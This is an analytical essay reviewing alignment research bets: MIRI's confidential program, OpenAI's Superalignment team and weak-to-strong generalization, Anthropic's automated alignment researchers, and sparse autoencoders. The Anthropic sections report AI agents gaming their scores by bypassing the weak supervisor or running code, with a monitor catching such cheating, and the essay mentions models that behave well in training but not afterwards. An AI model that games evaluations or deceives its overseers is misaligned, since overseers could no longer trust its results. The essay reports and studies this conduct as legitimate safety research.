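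Morgan and colleagues (2018) reported in *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* that between 2005 and 2010, each of the company's drug candidates had a 4% chance of getting from nomination to the end of phase III, the last large trials before approval. Between 2012 and 2016, the chance was 19%.

The review does not account for all of this improvement. AstraZeneca's research had been less productive than the industry average before 2011, and a company that reviews itself after a bad run will often do better next time by chance alone. AstraZeneca also changed its leadership and reorganised its laboratories in the same period. Few drugs get from nomination to the end of phase III in five years, so the 19% must combine the success rates of different drugs at different stages. The people who reported the improvement also worked for the company.

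A company can also raise its success rate without doing better research, by refusing to try anything risky. If AstraZeneca had nominated only a fifth as many candidates, it would have ended up with about the same number of successful drugs as before, at a much lower cost. A hits-based funder that copied this approach might lose its few large successes along with its failures.

Independent evidence supports the most specific lesson. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that, across the industry, drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. AstraZeneca had therefore found a real warning sign in its own failures, though nobody can say how much of the rise from 4% to 19% came from acting on it.

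### How far the methods apply to alignment research

The table compares the main reviews. AstraZeneca's review is closest to what an alignment funder would want, because it covered failures, recorded why each project ended, and looked for differences that someone could have seen in advance.

| Review | Design | Sample | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Back from improved weapons | 20 systems, 710 events | 0.3% of events were undirected science | Ignored research before 1945 and anything the older weapon already used |
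| TRACES | Back from new products | 5 innovations | About 70% of events were non-mission research | Few cases, and looser rules for sorting events |
| Comroe and Dripps | Back from medical advances | 10 advances, 529 key articles | 62% of key articles were basic research | Result depended on a broad definition of "basic" |
| RAND's Project Retrosight | Forward from grants | 29 grants | Clinical work had more social impact, basic work more academic impact | Small sample; misses work that others avoided |
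| AstraZeneca | All projects, including closed ones | Small-molecule drug projects, 2005–2010 | Genetic evidence went with better results | Many other changes before the second measurement |

Alignment funders can easily adopt some of these practices. They can list every large bet they made in a given year before they look at the results, so they don't choose only memorable successes or embarrassing failures. Two people can classify the same project separately, as Hindsight's teams did with the torpedo. The disputes over basic research came largely from definitions, so funders should define "failure," "contribution" and "useful result" before they start counting.

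The statistics will not transfer so well, because alignment research has few large projects. Suppose a funder made ten bets with a 4% chance of success each, reviewed the results, and then made ten more with a 19% chance each, an improvement as large as AstraZeneca's. There would still be about a 24% chance that the second group had no more successes than the first, and the funder might conclude that the review had been useless. Alignment funders will usually learn more from examining how each project failed than from comparing success rates.

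Alignment research also lacks a good outside test of success. Hindsight counted an idea if it ended up in a weapon that the military bought, and a drug has to work in trials before regulators approve it. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be counting the methods that AI companies use in their products, but adoption shows only that a method is valuable to the company. By that measure, RLHF would be one of the field's greatest successes, even though people dispute whether it has made AI safer.

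Drug researchers can also observe the outcome they care about, which is whether patients recover, even if it takes years. Much alignment research is meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist today, so researchers have to test it on a stand-in, as Redwood did with injuries in stories. Medicine uses stand-ins too, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks, but doctors can later check whether a drug that lowered cholesterol also prevented heart attacks, and they have sometimes found that it did not. Alignment researchers cannot make the same check until the more capable systems exist, so a reviewer may know that a method failed on its stand-in but not whether it would have failed at its real task.

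## What did MIRI's confidential research program leave behind?

Redwood published both its stand-in task and its results, so outsiders can argue about what they mean. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept private the technical details of the research program it began in 2017 and largely gave up in 2020, though its leaders publicly described their hopes, spending and eventual disappointment.

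### A different foundation for AI

Developers train almost all modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI's leaders believed a very capable system trained this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI (2017) told donors it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older work.

Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) gave the fullest public description of the program. The ideas came from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher Benya Fallenstein and Soares himself, who was then executive director. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent that would work on a similarly wide range of problems but be transparent from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. They also planned to write software to test their intuitions about alignment, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close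 links to formal logic.

Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that students today are not, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares admitted that the evidence for such progress was mostly abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. A team can feel less confused every month without getting closer to a usable method, so this measure gave MIRI few clear chances to notice that it was failing.

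The program was separate from agent foundations, though commentators often confuse the two. Agent foundations is MIRI's older research on how an ideal reasoner should think and act when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Its public results include logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved; Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings; and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. MIRI kept some of its agent foundations work private too, but it did not include this research in what it later called a failure. The two programs shared a philosophy, and Soares warned that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not like the new work either. Still, the failure of a software project is only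 weak evidence about the value of the theorems from agent foundations.

### Who paid for it

MIRI grew quickly because it thought good engineers could now speed up its research, which had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. The table combines figures from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) and later reports.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | Research staff | Leaders' view of the new research |
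|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1m (budget) | Plan to hire about ten people in two years | Just starting |
| 2018 | $3.75m | Three hired | Steady progress, but much slower than they wanted |
| 2019 | About $6m | Team of 20, counting one person due to start in February | Slower than expected, with exciting results still to come |
| 2020 | $7.7m | Some people left as plans changed | "Largely failed" |

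The total, just under $20 million, is an upper limit on the program's cost because it also includes agent foundations, recruitment workshops, about $300,000 for a new office and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI called the new research its largest focus but did not publish how much of the budget it received. If it received half, the program cost about $10 million, or 2.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

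Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the main funder. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had written a very positive review of MIRI's public work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable. The grant was for general support, so it also helped pay for work the reviewer had not assessed.

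Two larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy gave $2.65 million over two years in 2019, and MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million in April 2020. Together with money still due from the earlier grant, this covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. A small committee of staff and outside advisers set the amounts by averaging their votes. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* conceded that the foundation was not vetting or overseeing these organisations as closely as it wanted, and warned that other donors sometimes thought the foundation's investigations were deeper than they were.

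Eight months after the largest grant, MIRI announced that the program had failed. Calling the grant a mistake for that reason would be outcome bias, especially since MIRI was free to spend the money on something else. A fairer criticism is that by April 2020 MIRI's leaders had twice reported slower progress than they wanted, and the public record does not show that anyone outside MIRI had examined the private research to find out why.

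### What "largely failed" meant

In late 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. A year later, in a fundraising post by MIRI (2019), he said he was disappointed by the pace but still predicted results that would excite the team "before too long". He attributed the delay to spending more time than expected clearing up his own confusions. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published his conclusion that the project had "largely failed".

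Soares meant by this that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. He was unsure whether the team had implemented its ideas badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory. It would therefore go too far to say that MIRI had found the theory false.

MIRI stopped the program partly because Soares thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. Even a sound approach could have been worth abandoning for that reason, and someone who expected to have another 50 years might have continued after seeing the same results.

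An outsider has little reason to blame the theory more than the execution. In the earlier Bayesian table, a reader who thought the execution had a 50% chance of being sound lowered the probability that the idea was right only from 30% to 21% after a failure. The table assumed a test that succeeds 80% of the time if the idea is right and the execution is sound, and 5% of the time otherwise. Nobody outside MIRI can confirm that its tests were that good.

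### What outsiders can and cannot know

The public record is good enough to review some of MIRI's management decisions, but not the research.

| Subject | Public | Known only to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Broad themes, and the reasons for avoiding gradient descent | The proposed algorithms and the theory behind them |
| Tests | Almost nothing | What the team built, what it expected and what happened |
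| Cost | MIRI's total spending and main grants | The share that went to this program |
| Reason for stopping | Slow progress and the leaders' loss of hope | The particular results that changed their minds |

MIRI could have revealed more about its new program simply by publishing progress grades, as it had for its agent foundations research. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. His predictions totaled 12, and his later grades for the published work totaled 8. Two areas met his predictions and three fell short. These grades reveal no technical secrets, and a similar set for the new program might have shown the trouble earlier.

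More of MIRI's 2018 research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so MIRI cautioned that the grades on the predictions were a poor guide to its overall progress. It then stopped registering predictions because it could not tell how much of the next year's work it would publish.

### What the failure changed inside MIRI

The failure changed decisions. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others began new experiments, while the leaders searched for a better plan. According to MIRI (2024), its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. If MIRI would otherwise have spent half of a $7 million annual budget, or $3.5 million a year, on the program for two more years, stopping freed $7 million. The value of those savings depends on how MIRI used them, and MIRI did not settle on a new course until 2023.

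MIRI's new course was to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of AI systems smarter than people. By 2024 it had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and across the field. The confidential program probably contributed to this pessimism. MIRI also changed course because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made powerful AI seem closer, and because politicians had turned out to be more willing to listen than it expected.

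MIRI also announced in a newsletter that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. This came more than three years after the confidential program failed, so the two events should not be treated as one.

Outsiders can trace a few other benefits. While working mainly on the new research, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how a reasoning system could justify trusting a successor it builds. MIRI's search for engineers also brought people into the field. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018. One participant went on to join MIRI, four became interns and several joined other safety organisations. Some of them might have joined the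 field without MIRI, and an organisation could have run the workshops without the research program.

### Was the secrecy justified?

MIRI announced in 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. Soares mainly worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people make it more powerful.

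Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the upper and lower limits of a calculation so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. It makes computers more reliable without making them faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should publish them widely. Probability theory cannot be used on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it would be hard to know in advance which of the two a new idea resembled, and that finding out might take years.

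He also expected secrecy to improve the research. Some researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He thought explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time and help them very little. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, whose hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

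Soares said he expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money. The last prediction seems to have come true among smaller donors. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that the campaign raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million, and that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt unable to judge the work. Lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law may also have contributed to the shortfall. The $7.7 million grant a few months later was almost 13 times what the campaign had raised, so MIRI could still grow under the policy, but secrecy made it more dependent on a funder that admitted its own checks were inadequate.

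The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot tell from a team's silence whether it has made a dangerous discovery or none at all. One independent reviewer of alignment charities pointed out in 2019 that clever, isolated groups have often spent years on pointless work, and that a team may enjoy believing it has exciting secrets. MIRI announced its own failure, which makes deliberate deception less likely but does not show that the research was good. Defenders replied that few outsiders had engaged with MIRI's work even when it was public, so openness might not have brought much useful criticism. But one qualified reader's review of logical induction helped change a multimillion-dollar decision.

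Several of the reasons for secrecy weakened once the work stopped. A team that has moved on no longer needs to protect its concentration, and a description of what went wrong is more useful than a half-finished theory. The danger that publishing would speed up AI has probably shrunk too. Soares argued in 2018 that this danger would matter less if powerful AI were close, because new theory would have little time to influence it, and MIRI now thinks such AI may be only a few years away. The best remaining argument for silence is that the theory might be right, and publishing the failed attempt could then help someone else complete it.

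### Checking the work without publishing it

A funder could have paid a trusted specialist to examine the program under a confidentiality agreement. The specialist would report whether the team had built working software, whether its tests could have revealed a flaw in the theory, and which of Soares's three explanations best fitted the evidence. The public would learn the specialist's conclusions without seeing the algorithms. Finding someone qualified and independent would be difficult, because Open Philanthropy had struggled to find a suitable reviewer even for MIRI's public research. A reviewer who could not judge the theory could still compare the team's private predictions with its results.

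Delayed release would let MIRI wait until it understood the risks better. Soares mentioned this option in 2018, along with sharing results only with other closed research groups. He recognised that delay leaves others less time to build on the work and makes them more likely to duplicate it. If a project failed, another group might therefore spend money on the same approach without knowing that it had failed.

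Even a short account of the failure could be worthwhile. Suppose it took $100,000 of staff time to write and would persuade another team not to spend $10 million on the same approach. If the account contained nothing dangerous, it would pay for itself as long as there was more than a 1% chance that such a team would appear. A 1% chance seems plausible, though few groups have shown interest in replacing gradient descent. MIRI could have left out the algorithms and described only the milestones it missed, which would have lowered the risk but might have made the warning less convincing.

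### Was agent foundations worth its cost?

People still disagree about whether MIRI's public research was a good use of money, and the argument resumed in 2026. Richard Ngo, whose wider criticism of the field includes its part in creating ChatGPT, considers agent foundations the only area of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. He argues that deep scientific theories still work in unprecedented situations, and that people will need such theories when AI becomes much more capable than they are. He thinks funders gave the area far too little. Ngo now works in it, although he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

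One critic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory resembling physics, so any neat theory has to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule out such a theory, but weak evidence that one is within reach. Like the Pentagon's Project Hindsight, it starts from successes. It also leaves out the subjects in which people looked for simple laws and never found them, though Ngo accepts that some subjects have stayed messy.

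Another critic pointed out that if agent foundations did produce a deep understanding of intelligence, companies could use it to build more powerful AI. MIRI kept its research secret for the same reason. Ngo believes the research helps alignment much more than it helps capabilities, but he acknowledged he had not yet made that case properly.

Supporters can point to some influence on the rest of the field. Garrabrant and a MIRI intern, Evan Hubinger, helped write a 2019 paper on the possibility that a trained AI system could develop goals different from the ones its developers trained it to pursue. Many researchers now study that possibility through experiments on modern models. Yet one early contributor to agent foundations called it "'only' an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are building today.

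Some of the researchers have joined a new team at Resolution. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, lists Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, another contributor to MIRI's public research, among its members. Gillen argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but that AI developers cannot, and will need to learn how before they can safely build superintelligent systems.

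MIRI's leaders would probably agree about the need, but they no longer expect the research to meet it in time. A funder mainly has to decide whether they are right about the timing. The work is cheap by the standards of today's field, so even a small chance of a major theory could justify a few million dollars a year. But the theory would have to be ready before developers need it, and more than a decade of agent foundations research has not yet produced a method they can use to align a modern AI system.

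## What did OpenAI's Superalignment team leave behind?

MIRI's leaders ended their confidential program after they lost hope in it. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team about ten months into a planned four years, long before the team could test its central idea. At least two former members of the team have continued to pursue that idea at Anthropic.

### A four-year plan

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team focused on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Sutskever and Leike expected RLHF to fail once a model's answers became too complicated for people to judge.

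OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use much more computing power to expand its work and align more capable systems step by step. Since people would have to trust this first AI researcher, the team planned to use other AI systems to help evaluate its work and to search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

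OpenAI said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. If the team fell short, the company hoped the team's findings would at least help people plan. These statements give a reviewer a clearer standard than most alignment bets do, but the announcement contained no milestones for the first three years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it had moved them into its wider research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Some continued similar work there. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI were still at the company that August, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

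### The promise of 20%

OpenAI had also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All six said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of the six said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it had existed from the start.

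The six spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their shares in the company. Leike publicly supported part of their account when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team should have received about 17 units in its ten months under the first reading and about 4 under the second. Under the third, if OpenAI planned to provide one unit a year until the final year, the team was due less than one. The sources' evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise under the first reading. Under the other two, the team would not have been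 due the full 20% so early, and OpenAI could in theory still deliver the rest by July 2027, though no longer to the team.

In the summer of 2024, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to meet the pledge. The company replied that it was keeping its word and had always meant the 20% to go to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described safety work on current models as additional, so its reply widened the promise. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept even the wider promise without figures for what each team received.

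### What the team actually cost

A retrospective should measure the bet's cost by the resources the team used, because OpenAI could use the chips it withheld for something else. Suppose the pledged computing power was worth $100 million, the team used a tenth of it, staff cost $10 million, and the findings were worth $40 million. The bet then cost $20 million and was worth making. A reviewer who counted the full pledge would put the cost at $110 million and call the same bet a large loss. Counting the full pledge would also credit OpenAI for computing power it may not have provided.

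Employing 25 people for ten months would cost about $10.4 million at the $500,000 per person per year that Arb Research assumed for AI companies. This estimate is reasonable but rough, because OpenAI may have paid twice that rate and the team may have been smaller at first. The cost of computing is unknown.

In December 2023, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant program with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, non-profits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships to graduate students. The program is the only part of the effort with a publicly known cost, but its results are hard to find. A reviewer would probably have to trace the recipients and search their papers' acknowledgements. The grants should count as a separate bet, since outside researchers could use the money whether or not the team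 survived.

The team's low actual cost also means that its closure is much better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about automated alignment research. Suppose someone gave the plan a 30% chance of being sound, and thought a sound plan had a 1% chance of succeeding within ten months on limited computing power. If the plan didn't succeed in that time, their confidence that it was sound would fall only to 29.8%.

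### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The team did finish one substantial test of a smaller question. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how well people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI.

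The team first trained the small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to measure the ceiling, which is how well it could do with good supervision.

A student might simply learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training, so the weak labels may only need to show it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

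PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, for a PGR of 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. In this example, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would get 16% of questions wrong.

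The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR from ordinary training on weak labels | Improvement the team found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
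| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors; sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Higher scores, especially for large students, from training a chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | A gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 from first training on the conversations without the ratings |

The large improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but it slightly hurt the smaller students. The chain of intermediate models that helped with chess did not help on the chatbot task. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues did not recommend using any of them in practice yet.

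The weakest result was on the chatbot task, the one closest to what companies do in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman systems without further improvements, which is a useful negative result.

Two differences from the real problem may have made even these results too optimistic. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which may make it easier for them to copy a human supervisor's mistakes than it was for these students to copy a small model's. The students had also been trained on a lot of human writing about similar tasks, whereas nobody can write superhuman answers for a future system to train on. The team began to address the second problem by using an older image classifier to supervise a newer vision model whose initial training had included no labels, and the newer model still did much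 better than its supervisor.

The experiments did not test a student that was trying to deceive its supervisor, so a high PGR would not rule out the kind of system Redwood had feared, which behaves well in training but not afterwards.

### What other researchers did with the idea

The problem quickly attracted theorists. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites at least four theoretical papers on it from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2025. Much of this work is about why a student can outperform its teacher and when it will stop doing so. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the weak model's quality and what the training rewards. It also warns against training the student for too long, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that when the gap between the models was large, the student's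 accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once.

Adding more weak labels does not always help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments in which adding examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its teacher. A company following the original plan therefore cannot assume that collecting more human judgments will make up for the mistakes in them.

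Other researchers returned to the disappointing chatbot task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests models that predict preferences on a different dataset from the one they trained on. It separates the accuracy lost to the change of data from the accuracy lost to training on a weak model's labels. Weak labels lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points with ordinary training, 1.05 with a confidence-based method and 0.23 with the paper's own method, ANCHOR. Much of ANCHOR's remaining shortfall came from the change of data, which would have lowered accuracy even with correct labels. These figures do not show directly how far the field has moved beyond the team's PGR of 0.1, because a PGR measures a share of a gap, not percentage points of accuracy.

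Some of the later work has little to do with alignment. *DC-W2S* (2026), for example, adapts the idea to train models that check reasoning in biology, where reliable labels are scarce. A reviewer could count this as a benefit of the original paper, but it is not evidence of progress toward supervising superintelligence.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Researchers at Anthropic later took up the team's larger plan and tested it on the problem from the team's own paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Their co-authors included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former member of the Superalignment team. The paper uses the PGR and one of its starting methods from Burns and colleagues.

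Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chatbot preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their results. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000 in computing and model use. The $18,000 excludes the researchers' salaries and the cost of developing Claude.

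The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 result partly measured how well they had adapted to one test. Some also cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the weak supervisor. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of these tricks.

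Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had set up the trial poorly. The agents had solved a small version of the problem, but the trial did not show that their solution worked on a commercial model.

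#### Ten alignment failures

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of work. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours designing ways to retrain a small model. A separate program scored every attempt and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

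The best method for each fault also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour mostly confirmed the improvement. The agents tried 1,601 methods. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of them, usually an agent rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the ten reported methods involved cheating.

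For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply through many ideas than that their ideas are better than people's.

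The check on general abilities was also loose. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The tests were too small to reliably distinguish drops of that size from chance, so the methods passed. A company would need larger tests before using the methods in a product.

The closest match to the Superalignment plan was a separate trial in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were almost equal on the researchers' measure of general capability, and the Superalignment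 team had wanted a method that worked across a much larger difference.

All of this work also relied on faults a computer could score. An automated researcher would be most valuable on problems that nobody has a good test for, where it could make mistakes or cheat unnoticed. Wen and colleagues hope that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually let people train agents for such problems. That part of the 2023 plan is still mostly untested.

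### How much credit belongs to the team?

The plan for an automated alignment researcher was older than the Superalignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) notes that training AI to do alignment research was already one of three main aims of Leike's previous group at OpenAI, most of whose members joined Superalignment. Without the new team, Leike would probably have pursued the same idea with fewer people and less publicity, so Superalignment should be credited only with what the extra people and publicity added.

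The team has a stronger claim to the weak-to-strong test. Wen and colleagues used the team's problem, measure and published method, so a reviewer can identify a later research decision that the paper influenced. However, the test needs only two models and a set of questions, and researchers had been discussing similar experiments with less and more knowledgeable people since 2021. Another group might well have developed it within a year or two. OpenAI's special contribution was access to the GPT-4 family, which let the team show that the effect held over a very wide range of model sizes. Anthropic's version used two small, freely available models, so other groups could copy the most widely reused part of the work with far less computing power than OpenAI had promised the team.

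Kirchner worked on the 2023 paper and both Anthropic studies, and Leike worked on the 2023 paper and the first Anthropic study. Their experience at OpenAI surely helped, but both might have become leading alignment researchers without the Superalignment team. The later work also doesn't show that closing the team was harmless, since they might have achieved as much or more if OpenAI had supported them for the full four years.

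Anthropic's agents also depended on models far more capable than any available in 2023. Even with every chip it expected, the Superalignment team might have waited two years or more for a model that could do useful research. The team deserves little credit for the agents' abilities, because AI companies were going to build such models anyway for commercial reasons. It deserves more credit for giving researchers a problem to test the agents on, with measurable results and experiments that cost little to run.

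Even a modest share of the credit might justify the team's actual cost. Suppose the team spent $20 million on staff and computing, and the paper started a line of research one year earlier than it would otherwise have begun. If companies and universities now spend $10 million a year on that research, and it is worth three times what it costs, its net benefit is $20 million a year. Gaining one extra year of it would cover the team's cost before counting any of its other work. Both the spending and the return are guesses. The same paper would have been much harder to justify if the team had used the full 20% of computing that OpenAI pledged.

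## What did the investment in sparse autoencoders teach?

Many labs adopted sparse autoencoders to read a model's internal activity, and this work had far more time to show results than OpenAI's Superalignment team did. But researchers spent more than a year improving sparse autoencoders before most checked carefully whether they were more useful than simpler tools. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team checked in early 2025, a method that required far fewer resources performed better, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

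### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has numbers. It therefore represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter for any one word.

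A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of features, f(x), and a decoder uses the features to rebuild the activation as x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The autoencoder learns W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec during training. The function σ sets most features to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU for σ, which has a separate threshold for each feature. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Gemma Scope's smallest autoencoders have about 16,000 features and its largest about a million, but only a small fraction are active at once.

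Training reduces a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first part of the loss is the squared error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. Suppose one autoencoder rebuilds an activation with a squared error of 10 using 50 features, and another has a squared error of 7 using 100. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 15 and 17, so training favours the first. If λ is 0.05, they are 12.5 and 12, so training favours the second.

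Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, they collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and a person or another language model labels what those texts have in common. Researchers hoped this would give them a readable list of the concepts a model was using at any moment. Developers could then watch for a feature linked to deception, or "steer" the model by making a feature stronger or weaker. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then talked about the bridge constantly. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes how popular the method became that year.

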